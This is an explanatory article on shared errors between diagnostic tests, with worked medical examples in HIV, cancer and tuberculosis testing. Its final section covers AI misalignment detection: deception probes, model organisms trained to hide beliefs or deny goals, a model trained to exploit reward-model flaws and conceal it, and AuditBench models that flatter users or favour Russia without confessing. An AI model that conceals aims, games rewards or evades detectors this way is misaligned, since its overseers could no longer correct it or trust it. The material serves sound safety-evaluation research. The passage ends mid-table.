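A short humerus alone multiplies the odds of Down syndrome by about 6.8. Finding a short femur as well would multiply them by a further 4.8 if the two markers' errors were independent. When the model allows for dependence, the short femur multiplies them by only about 1.6, so it adds much less evidence than its own accuracy suggests.

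Analysing each marker separately gave almost the same results as assuming independence, even though its estimates of each marker's accuracy were close to the full model's. Studies that published only separate totals helped to estimate each marker's accuracy but not the dependence between markers. Earlier methods needed full counts from every study, so researchers first filled in missing counts with estimates, which can make the final results look more precise than they are.

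The data come from the 1990s, and Hudak and colleagues use them to demonstrate the method rather than to guide screening today. The size of the dependence is still well supported, because the 95% interval for the joint false positive rate is 1.5% to 4.2%, well above 0.4%.

### A sore throat example with little dependence

Their other example concerns group A streptococcus, a bacterium that causes some sore throats. The two tests are the McIsaac score, which doctors calculate from a patient's age, symptoms and signs, and a rapid test for the bacterium's antigens. The reference standard is a throat culture.

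Dependence between these tests was weak. The odds ratio was 3.2 among uninfected patients and 1.5 among infected ones, and both intervals included 1, so the errors could have been independent. Allowing for dependence lowered the AND rule's sensitivity only slightly, from 65.9% to 65.2%, and raised its false positive rate from 1.7% to 2.4%. It lowered the OR rule's sensitivity from 96.8% to 95.6%.

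Correlated errors could not raise the joint false positive rate by much. The rapid test is wrongly positive for only 3% of uninfected patients, so both tests can be wrong for at most 3%. The McIsaac score is wrongly positive for 57% of them, so the joint rate would be more than half of that maximum even if the errors were independent. If the odds ratio were as high as for the ultrasound markers, the joint rate would be about 2.9%. Doctors have less reason to worry about shared false positives when one test is so unspecific, but such a test also removes few of the other's errors. Here the McIsaac score eliminates about a fifth of the rapid test's false positives, and it would eliminate about two-fifths if the errors were independent.

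### Repeating a stool test for cancer

Repeating a test is a natural way to look for shared errors. Fanshawe and colleagues published all eight counts for repeated use of the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which detects traces of blood in stool. The data come from adults with symptoms whose samples went to an Oxford hospital laboratory between 2017 and 2020. Hospital records showed who had colorectal cancer.

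| | Both positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patients with cancer | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,299 patients without cancer | 63 | 66 | 48 | 1,122 |

The first test found 9 of the 10 cancers, a sensitivity of 90%. If the repeat had an independent 90% chance of finding the missed cancer, the OR rule would have an expected sensitivity of 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 99%. But the repeat missed the same cancer, so the rule's observed sensitivity was still 90%.

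This result depends on a single patient, and its 95% interval is 59.6% to 98.2%. If each test independently missed 1 cancer in 10, about one in ten samples of ten cancers would include at least one that both tests missed. The evidence that the tests tend to miss the same cancers is therefore weak.

The evidence for shared false positives is much stronger. If errors were independent, about 11 of the 1,299 patients without cancer would have had two false positives, but 63 did. A second positive result therefore raised the chance of cancer from 6.5% to only 11%, instead of the 40% or so expected with independent errors. Under the OR rule, repeating the test added 48 false positives and found no additional cancers.

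When researchers have data from only one test, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend calculating the results for a range of plausible correlations. For FIT, the OR rule's specificity is 81.1% if the errors are independent, 83.4% at a correlation of 0.25, 85.6% at 0.5 and 87.8% at 0.75. From this range, a researcher could tell how much the specificity depends on the correlation, but not which figure is right. The observed specificity was 86.4%, and the correlation among patients without cancer was 0.48.

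### How WHO looks for shared false reactivity

WHO asks countries to run verification studies, which check locally for shared false positives, before they choose their three HIV tests. WHO's *Toolkit to optimize HIV testing algorithms* provides a generic protocol, a list of prequalified products and a budget template for these studies. The studies are not meant to reassess each product's accuracy, which WHO has already assessed in nearly all cases.

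In the procedure Accrombessi and colleagues describe, a laboratory collects 100 to 230 specimens from adults who come for routine HIV testing and runs two HIV tests on each, an enzyme immunoassay and a rapid test. Only specimens that are negative on both enter the panel. The laboratory then tests every specimen with every candidate product, using two production lots, and counts a false reaction if either lot gives a positive result. The two tests used to define the panel cannot be candidates.

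In the 14-country analysis, each country tested between 4 and 13 products, usually on about 230 specimens. Sixteen of the 22 products had false positive rates below 1%, and two exceeded 2%. Products shared false reactions in nine countries according to the paper's country-by-country table, but eight according to its abstract. The studies led 11 of the 12 countries that already used rapid tests to change at least one product.

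One product's false positive rate ranged from 0.5% in one country to 7.5% in another, too wide a gap to attribute to chance in panels of this size. Shared errors are much rarer, so chance has more effect on how they differ between countries. Three pairs of products shared errors in Mali but not in Zambia. Yet if a pair shared errors on 0.5% of specimens in both countries, a panel of 230 would contain no shared errors about three times in ten. The two populations may really differ, or the Mali panel may have happened to include the few specimens that cause shared errors.

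Awoh and colleagues' more detailed report from Cameroon shows how thoroughly a laboratory can rule out careless errors. Two testers ran each product repeatedly on every specimen, using two lots, and a second reader confirmed each result. A positive result on any repeat counted as a false reaction. Because Cameroon was one of the 14 countries, the report is probably a fuller account of the same study rather than independent support for it.

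### What a panel without shared errors can rule out

A small panel can miss shared errors, however carefully the tests are repeated. Suppose two products share errors on a proportion p of uninfected people. The chance that a panel of n specimens contains no shared errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if an event does not occur in n observations, the upper 95% confidence limit for its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

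The limit for 230 specimens is 3/230, or 1.3%. Suppose 100,000 people take the two tests and 1% of them have HIV. At a joint false positive rate of 1.3%, about 1,290 people without HIV would test positive on both, compared with roughly 980 people with HIV. More than half of a pair's double positives can therefore be false even if the pair passed WHO's check with no shared errors.

Two independent tests, each with a specificity of 98%, would share errors on only 0.04% of uninfected people. To show that a pair's rate is no higher than this, a country would need to test about 7,500 specimens from uninfected people and find no shared errors. Choosing among many products weakens the evidence further. Ten products form 45 pairs, and if several of those pairs share errors at a low rate, some will show none in a small panel by chance. A country that picks a pair because it showed no shared errors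 may therefore pick one that does share them.

A panel of 230 specimens can still detect a severe problem. If two products shared errors on 1.5% of specimens, about the rate in Bukavu, the chance of seeing no shared errors in the panel would be only 3%. This calculation assumes that the panel represents all uninfected people who come for testing, which WHO's panels do not.

### The specimens that panels leave out

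Excluding every specimen that is positive on either of the two initial tests can remove the specimens most likely to reveal shared errors, because blood that reacts with several products is especially likely to react with one of those two. If only 5 of the 25 people whom Cameroon's laboratory excluded were uninfected but had cross-reacting antibodies, they would make up about 3% of all the uninfected people in the study. The laboratory could have used an RNA test to identify most of the true infections among the 25 and kept the others.

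By contrast, Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, deliberately included all specimens with inconclusive results. They collected their specimens from six testing sites in Guinea, Cameroon, Uganda, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A reference laboratory established true HIV status with an enzyme immunoassay, a line immunoassay that detects antibodies to separate viral proteins, and, where necessary, an antigen test and a test for viral DNA. It then ran eight rapid tests on the 1,474 specimens without HIV.

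The results look very different from those of the WHO panels, even for the same products.

| False positives | WHO panels (Accrombessi and colleagues) | Kosack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Determine | 25 of 2,619 (1.0%) | 124 of 1,474 (8.4%) |
| Bioline | 0 of 1,736 | 43 of 1,474 (2.9%) |

Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of specimens came from different years and partly different countries. But the gap is in the direction one would expect if one study removed difficult specimens and the other sought them out.

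Shared errors were common in Kosack and colleagues' specimens. Of the 438 specimens with at least one false positive, 143 had false positives on two or more tests, and two had them on six. Determine and a test called Vikia were both wrongly positive for 46 specimens, when about 5 would be expected if the tests' errors were independent. Determine and Uni-Gold, the pair MSF used in Bukavu, shared 11 false positives, compared with about 3 expected. Only one of the 28 possible pairs of tests had no false positives in common.

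These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary clients. The study included every inconclusive specimen but only some of the negative ones, so people with false reactions were overrepresented. Pooling six sites also creates some dependence between the tests' errors, because specimens from a site where many tests perform badly are more likely to react falsely on both tests in any pair.

In *Alert, but not alarmed*, a reply to a companion paper on the same specimens, WHO staff (Johnson, Sands and colleagues, 2017) argued that the sites might have used tiebreakers and misclassified inconclusive specimens as positive, which could explain the many false reactions. They also pointed out that a single positive rapid test is never enough for a diagnosis, and that every site could have built an accurate sequence of tests from the available products. Kosack and colleagues accepted that the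 inconclusive specimens may have raised the false positive rates, but maintained that such specimens are part of everyday HIV testing.

Kosack and colleagues estimated how whole sequences of tests would perform, weighting the specimens because negative ones were underrepresented. The PPV ranged from 75.8% to 100% when a diagnosis required two positive tests, and from 98.7% to 100% when it required three. At the site in Kitgum, Uganda, using Bioline after Determine gave a PPV of only 92.7%, even though Bioline had a specificity of 98.6% there. Requiring a third positive test therefore prevented most of the false positive diagnoses caused by shared errors, at sites where 8% to 37% of clients had HIV.

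Discordant specimens can also show that tests rarely share errors. *HIV point of care diagnosis*, a report on a pilot programme in Vietnam, describes 129 specimens that were positive on Determine. Two further rapid tests were both positive for 80 of these and both negative for the other 49, and provincial laboratories confirmed every result. The researchers left the 49 out of their accuracy table as indeterminate, but these specimens are the study's best evidence about shared errors, because each was a false positive on Determine that neither of the other tests repeated. By the rule of three, the chance that either test would repeat such an error was at most about 6%. In Bukavu, the chance of a repeat was probably between 30% and 75%. The comparison is inexact because the provincial laboratories also relied on antibody tests and might have confirmed a false positive that all three rapid tests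 shared.

### When only some people receive the reference standard

When the reference standard is invasive or expensive, people with positive results are usually more likely to have their true status checked. For example, doctors are reluctant to biopsy someone whose tests are normal. If researchers then analyse only the people who were checked, they overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* defines this as partial verification bias.

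*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan appears to have a sensitivity of 91% (50/55) and a specificity of 58% (35/60).

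Suppose that within each group, the patients who had a biopsy were typical of those who did not. Then about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, as do 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan's corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%, and its corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a few biopsy results, because each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten in the estimate. If the biopsies had found 3 such cancers instead of 5, it would be 69%, and if they had found 8, it would be 45%.

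Some studies check normal results against a weaker reference standard instead of leaving them unchecked. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the reference standard. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of an embolism appeared later.

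If only people with a positive result on at least one of two tests receive the reference standard, nobody learns which of the others have the disease, so the cases both tests missed go uncounted. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) cites a cancer screening trial in which both tests missed 81 of 335 cancers. The investigators found those 81 only because they had planned extra follow-up. Without it, they would have counted only the 254 cancers that at least one test detected, and the OR rule would have appeared to have a sensitivity of 100% instead of 76%.

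The Oxford stool data may have the same weakness. Doctors refer patients with a positive FIT for colonoscopy, but a cancer that both tests missed might never have reached the hospital records. Fanshawe and colleagues tried to correct for this with latent class analysis, which allows for errors in the reference standard. Their estimate of a single test's sensitivity fell from 90% to 82%, although the result depended partly on how many cancers they assumed the records had missed.

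Giving the second test to only some people can also make it look more sensitive than it is. Ringham and colleagues model a trial in which women with a normal mammogram have an MRI scan. In their example, mammography detects 69% of cancers and MRI detects 86%, but both miss the same 9%. MRI therefore finds 22 of every 31 cancers that mammography misses, or 71%. If only a tenth of the cancers that both tests miss are ever diagnosed, MRI will appear to have found 96% of the cancers that mammography missed. That is higher than both MRI's overall sensitivity of 86% and its actual sensitivity of 71% among the women who had the scan.

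Under the AND rule, incomplete verification is less of a problem for measuring false positives. Every shared false positive is among the people who tested positive on both tests, who are usually few. A programme that checks all of them against a reliable reference standard can count its false diagnoses directly, even if it checks no one else. Shared misses are among the people who tested negative on both, who may number in the thousands, so a programme has to check a large sample of them to find even a few.

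## Estimating accuracy when no test reveals the truth

Some conditions have no reference standard against which to check double positives. Culture detects active tuberculosis accurately, but no comparable test exists for latent infection, as Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. Researchers must then use only the results of imperfect tests to estimate both how many people are infected and how often each test is wrong.

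Dendukuri and Joseph use the example of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who took two tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm.

| | Stool examination positive | Stool examination negative |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody test positive | 38 | 87 |
| Antibody test negative | 2 | 35 |

Three different explanations fit the table exactly. If the stool examination is always right, 25% of the refugees were infected and the antibody test was wrongly positive for 87 of the 122 uninfected people. If the antibody test is always right, 77% were infected and the stool examination missed 87 of 125 infections. Everyone could even have been infected, provided that the two tests tend to detect the same people.

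### Agreement with an imperfect test

A common shortcut is to treat an established test as if it were always right and to score a new test by how often it agrees. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) derives the errors this causes. In its main example, 10% of people have the condition. The established test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and the new test has 90% for both.

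Among 10,000 people, the established test is positive for 600 with the condition and 450 without it. If the two tests err independently, the new test is positive for 540 of the 600 and 45 of the 450, so its sensitivity appears to be 585/1,050, or 56%. But if the new test repeats all 450 false positives, its sensitivity appears to be 990/1,050, or 94%. The new test is equally accurate in both cases but looks much better in the second only because it shares the established test's false positives.

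A test can look worse than it is even when it shares errors with the reference test. If the new test repeats half of the 450 false positives, its apparent sensitivity is 73%, still below the true 90%. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* argues more generally against the view that positively dependent errors must lead to overestimates.

Another method, discrepant analysis, uses a third test to decide the result when the first two disagree, and otherwise accepts their shared result. In the example, it would count all 450 shared false positives as real cases. Subtil and colleagues found that it often came closest to the truth when errors were independent, but the FDA considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity.

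### Three pieces of data for five unknowns

Latent class analysis treats every test as imperfect. It assumes that people belong to one of two groups, with and without the condition, and that nobody can observe which. The researcher first writes the probability of each pattern of results in terms of the unknown prevalence and accuracies. For two tests with independent errors and a prevalence of π, the probability that both are positive is

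π × Se1 × Se2 + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2).

The other patterns have similar formulas. A computer then searches for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that make the observed counts most likely.

This search has a single best answer only if the data contain enough information, a property statisticians call identifiability. Two tests produce four patterns of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent pieces of data. The five unknowns are the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Allowing for shared errors adds two more, a covariance for people with the condition and another for people without it.

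A larger study does not help, because testing a million refugees would measure the four shares more precisely but still provide only three independent pieces of data.

### A second population

In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) solved the problem by giving both tests to people from two populations. This doubles the pieces of data to six. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

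Their example compares two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, in a school district in the southern United States and in a sanatorium in Missouri.

| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

The method estimates prevalence at 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. It estimates that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of infections and is wrongly positive for 0.7% of uninfected people, and that the Tine test misses 3.1% and is wrongly positive for 1.6%. In a separate group of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimates. This comparison checks each test's miss rate, but not how often the tests give false positives, separately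 or together.

The solution depends on three assumptions. The first is that prevalence differs between the populations, which it clearly does here. The second is that each test is equally accurate in both, which is less certain. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* notes that accuracy can vary with characteristics such as sex and immune history, and sanatorium patients may have more severe disease than people in a school district.

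The third assumption is that the tests err independently. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The Mantoux and Tine tests, however, are both read from a hardened patch of skin on the arm after 48 hours. If only 1% of uninfected people reacted falsely to both, about 5 of the 14 double positives in the school district would be false, and prevalence there would be below 2%. The data can't be used to test the assumption, because all six pieces are needed to estimate the six unknowns.

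Adding populations does not remove the need to assume that the tests are independent within the infected and uninfected groups. With two covariances and three populations, there are nine pieces of data and nine unknowns, but still no unique answer. Each population is a mixture of the same two groups in different proportions, and many pairs of groups can produce the observed mixtures unless the tests are independent within each group, in which case only one pair can.

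### How three tests turn agreement into accuracy

A third test also makes the problem solvable, even in one population. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results, which give seven independent pieces of data. If the tests' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence.

The solution relies on how strongly each pair of tests agrees. Let a12 be the share of people who are positive on both tests 1 and 2, minus the share expected if their results were unrelated. Let J be a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. If errors are independent,

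a12 = π × (1 − π) × J1 × J2.

The other two pairs have matching formulas, which combine to give

a12 × a13 / a23 = π × (1 − π) × J1².

Researchers can then use the share of people who are positive on all three tests to separate the prevalence from J1. Every solution has a counterpart with the infected and uninfected groups swapped, so researchers must assume that a positive result is more common among the infected.

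Test 1 therefore looks accurate if it agrees strongly with tests 2 and 3, and less accurate if tests 2 and 3 agree strongly with each other. If tests 1 and 2 share errors, a12 rises, which raises the estimates of J1 and J2. The estimate of J3 falls, because a12 is in the denominator for test 3 (a13 × a23 / a12). *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the three-test solution in full and concludes that this solution has no basis when independence fails.

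The earlier worked example at 1% prevalence shows how far the estimates can go wrong. Tests 1 and 2 each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 in both groups. Suppose a researcher adds an equally accurate third test whose errors are independent of the other two tests' errors, then fits the standard model, which assumes all three tests' errors are independent.

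| | True value | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 3.8% |
| Sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity of tests 1 and 2 | 95% | 97.6% |
| Sensitivity of test 3 | 90% | 26% |
| Specificity of test 3 | 95% | 95% |
| PPV when tests 1 and 2 are both positive | 25% | 98% |

The model treats most of the shared false positives as real cases. Test 3 is correctly negative for nearly all of these people, so it appears to miss most cases. A researcher might well discard it, although it is the best check on the other two tests. The model reproduces all eight observed shares exactly, so checking its fit would not reveal the error.

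### Simulations of shared errors

Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, simulated this problem. In one setting, 5% of 2,000 people had a disease, and each of three tests missed 10% of cases and was wrongly positive for 25% of healthy people. The errors of two of the tests had a correlation of 0.25 among healthy people and none among the sick. On average, the standard model estimated the prevalence at 11%. It estimated that the two correlated tests missed almost no cases and that the third missed 41%.

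This result comes partly from how Torrance created the dependence. The simulation split the extra double false positives equally between people who were positive and negative on the third test. As a result, when the first two tests were both wrong about a healthy person, the third was wrong 36% of the time instead of 25%. If the third test were fully independent, the formulas would give the correct miss rate for the dependent tests, 10%, but would underestimate their false positive rate as 18% instead of 25%. The third test's estimated miss rate would be 53%, even higher than in the simulation.

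*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* reports a similar distortion at a prevalence of 3%. Two weak tests had sensitivities of 70% and 65%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.6. The third test was independent and had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, but the standard model estimated its sensitivity at 13%.

### When ignoring dependence does little harm

The distortion is often smaller than in these examples, which combine a rare disease with substantial dependence. *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance* (Torrance-Rynard and Walter, 1997) found that the standard model often produces relatively little bias, but that the bias can be more serious when both prevalence and specificity are low, as in population screening.

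In Torrance's simulations, the estimates depended heavily on prevalence. When the prevalence was 40% instead of 5%, with the same error rates and the same correlation of 0.25, the model estimated the prevalence at 41%. It estimated that the dependent tests missed 5% and 6% of cases and the third test missed 15%, although all three had a true miss rate of 10%. When the false positive rate was also 10% and the correlation was only 0.1, all three estimated miss rates were between 9% and 11%.

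When a disease is common, most people who test positive on both tests have it, so a few shared false positives barely change how often the tests agree. High accuracy also reduces the effect of correlated errors. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, found that when sensitivities were high, a model could estimate accuracy well even if it estimated the correlations badly.

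The 2017 simulations and those of Keddie and colleagues reached different conclusions about ignoring dependence between tests, perhaps partly because they differed in prevalence, test accuracy and how many tests shared errors.

As in the Bukavu example, a model can estimate each test's accuracy fairly well and still be badly wrong about two tests combined. Suppose the prevalence in the worked example is 40% instead of 1%. The model then estimates the prevalence at 39% and the third test's sensitivity at 86%, both close to the truth. Yet it implies that only 0.1% of people who are positive on tests 1 and 2 are healthy, when the true figure is 4.4%.

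### Adding prior information

If the data cannot determine every unknown, researchers can use outside information. In a Bayesian analysis, they express their existing beliefs about each unknown as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the data. With two tests in one population, they need informative priors on at least two unknowns if the tests' errors are independent, and on at least four if the model includes two covariances.

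For the *Strongyloides* tests, Dendukuri and Joseph used earlier studies and the opinions of tropical disease specialists. The specialists thought the stool examination detects 7% to 47% of infections and the antibody test 63% to 92%. They were very unsure of the antibody test's specificity, which they put between 31% and 96%. Dendukuri and Joseph had no useful information about the covariances, so they treated every possible positive value as equally likely.

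| | Assuming independence | Allowing for dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (95% interval) | 76% (52% to 91%) | 85% (54% to 99%) |
| Sensitivity of the stool examination | 31% | 27% |
| Sensitivity of the antibody test | 89% | 83% |

Allowing for dependence lowered the estimated sensitivity of both tests, because some of their agreement no longer counted as evidence of accuracy. It also raised the estimated prevalence, since less sensitive tests would have missed more infections. Fixing both covariances at their highest possible values increased the prevalence estimate to 91%.

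The drawback is that the answer depends on the priors, however large the study. The 95% interval for prevalence was 53% to 99% with a pessimistic prior for the antibody test's specificity (35% to 70%), and 76% to 99% with an optimistic one (70% to 100%). When the strength of the dependence between two tests is unknown, Dendukuri and Joseph suggest varying the covariance and reporting how much the conclusions change.

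Ling and colleagues took their priors for sensitivity and specificity from a meta-analysis of a skin test and a blood test for latent tuberculosis. They allowed for dependence because both tests measure immune responses to the same bacterium. For the covariances, they too treated every possible positive value as equally likely.

### Modelling severity and adding tests

Instead of adding covariances directly, a researcher can model what causes them. In Dendukuri and Joseph's random effects model, each person has an unobserved intensity, I, which might represent the severity of the disease. The probability of a positive result is

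Φ(a + b × I),

where Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The value of a sets the test's general tendency to be positive, and b sets how strongly the result depends on intensity. Each test has its own a and b for infected people and another pair for uninfected people. If b is zero, the errors are independent. If b is positive for both tests, their errors are positively dependent.

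This is a continuous version of the hidden factor described earlier. For the refugees, it gave a prevalence of 82%, close to the covariance model's 85%. Its 95% interval, 52% to 98%, was just as wide as the covariance model's because describing the cause of the dependence does not supply the missing data.

Four tests produce 15 independent pieces of data. If the tests' errors are independent, there are only nine unknowns to estimate, which leaves six pieces of data to check whether the model fits. Torrance found that this check was fairly good at detecting dependence, and that the estimates were less biased than with three tests. However, the comparison favors four tests, because the strongest dependence in the four-test simulations was at most half as strong as in the three-test ones. Torrance notes that the results might differ if the amount of dependence were equal.

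A fourth test also doubles the number of result patterns, so each contains fewer people and the estimates become less precise. Four tests still don't provide enough data to estimate all the possible dependence between them. They form six pairs, and two covariances for each pair would raise the number of unknowns from nine to 21, more than the 15 pieces of data.

### Different models that fit equally well

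Researchers must therefore choose a simpler model of dependence. Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* describes two common choices. A Gaussian random effects model lets accuracy vary continuously from person to person, while a finite mixture model divides people into a few distinct types.

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong model of the dependence between test errors can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, the usual checks may not distinguish between these models. Poor fit can reveal that the errors are not independent, but a model that fits well may still describe their dependence incorrectly.

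*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* presents a method that alternates between estimating the tests' accuracy and estimating their dependence, starting from values the researcher supplies. In a simulated example with a prevalence of 3%, the method usually came close to the truth when the starting values were good. But for two of the six sets of reasonable starting values, its estimate of the best test's sensitivity was wrong by more than 50 percentage points, even though the wrong answers fitted the data as well as the right ones.

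Cerullo and colleagues compared three kinds of model on simulated data. The first assumes independence, the second is a latent trait model (the random effects approach described above), and the third is a multivariate probit model, which gives each pair of tests its own correlation. The independence model did badly for most kinds of dependence. The latent trait model performed acceptably on data that matched its assumptions, but it was sometimes worse than the independence model when the correlations varied widely between pairs.

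The multivariate probit model performed best overall, and the researchers recommend it. It had an advantage, because the simulated data with widely varying correlations came from this model. The model also lets users limit the correlations, for example by requiring them to be positive, but those limits are again prior information.

The most effective remedy is to establish the true diagnosis for some of the people tested. According to the National Institutes of Health, the statisticians who issued the 2004 warning later showed that doing so for even a small percentage of people makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence between tests. This can be done when a reference standard exists but is too expensive or invasive to use on everyone. In the worked example at 1% prevalence, the standard model predicts that nearly all of 20 people who are positive on both tests 1 and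 2 have the disease, but a reference standard would find it in about 5.

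## Interpretability and behavioural tests as evidence of AI misalignment

No reference standard for misalignment exists yet, so researchers cannot check even a few AI models against one. Instead, they have two kinds of imperfect test. Behavioural tests examine what a model says and does, and interpretability tests examine the calculations inside it. Because the two work so differently, one might expect their errors to be independent, as Hui and Walter did for an X-ray and a blood test. Researchers have measured the accuracy of each kind many times but have barely measured how often both are wrong about the same case.

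### What each kind of test measures

A behavioural test puts a model in a scenario and scores what it does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes the basic question as whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. The scenario can be a single question or a long task in which the model runs code and uses other software on its own. Researchers often include an opportunity to misbehave, such as a programming task that is easy to cheat on. A person or another AI model reads the transcript and scores it. The result is positive if the score passes a threshold, or if an auditor can name an unintended aim that explains the behaviour.

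Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is also behavioural evidence because the model produces it as output. A monitor that reads it has more evidence than one that reads only answers and actions.

Interpretability tests use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it calculates at each layer as it processes text. The simplest such test is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations h at one layer and computes

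score = w · h + b.

A linear probe for deception multiplies each activation by a weight, then sums the results and a constant to give a score. Researchers choose the weights so that the score is high for examples they have labelled as deceptive and low for those labelled as honest. The test result is positive if the score exceeds a threshold, which researchers often set so that 1% of honest examples exceed it.

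Other interpretability tools need more judgement, because someone has to decide whether their output is evidence of misalignment. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features that people can name, such as "AI regulation". An activation oracle is an AI model that describes another model's activations in words.

A positive result on a deception probe means only that the model's activations resemble those in the examples labelled deceptive. The model may be lying because a user told it to, and a misaligned model can do harm without stating anything false.

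### How well probes detect deception

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not give the sensitivity or specificity at the threshold a developer would use.

In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on contrasting honest and deceptive examples to detect deception by Llama-3.3-70B. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, according to a summary in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The probes also reacted to some scenarios that were merely about deception. The deception in the test data was visible in the model's text.

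The Apollo paper reported a sensitivity of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After the correction, the sensitivity was 73.2%.

Accuracy also depends on the model under test. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that linear probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The probes were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% of the time on versions that reason before answering. In some models, nearly 100 separate directions in the activations carried information about deception, so a probe trained on one kind of lie may miss another.

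Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes that detect lies told on instruction also detect lies a model learned in training. They trained 13 "model organisms", models with a planted problem. One set acts on a belief about the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, such a model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word endings, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

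The researchers compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Three used the model's activations or the probabilities it assigns to its answers. When the original models were prompted to lie, the median balanced accuracies of these three were between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained model organisms, they fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the model organisms, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

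More training data seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, roughly half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at maths. A much simpler method, which asks each model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no", had the same median AUROC as the probe, 0.91.

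### Audits of models with planted behaviours

An audit is closer to what a developer would do before releasing a model, because the auditors do not know what they are looking for. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, one team trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring system used in its training, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three found the aim using behavioural tests, interpretability tools and samples of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on the training data and that the team without access to it failed. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how well behavioural tests or interpretability tools work alone.

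*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator could always chat with the model, and the researchers varied which extra tool the investigator had. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

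| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Behavioural | 35.5% |
| Results of an automated behavioural audit | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Varied prompts that the model completes as plain text | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Interpretability | 22.3% |

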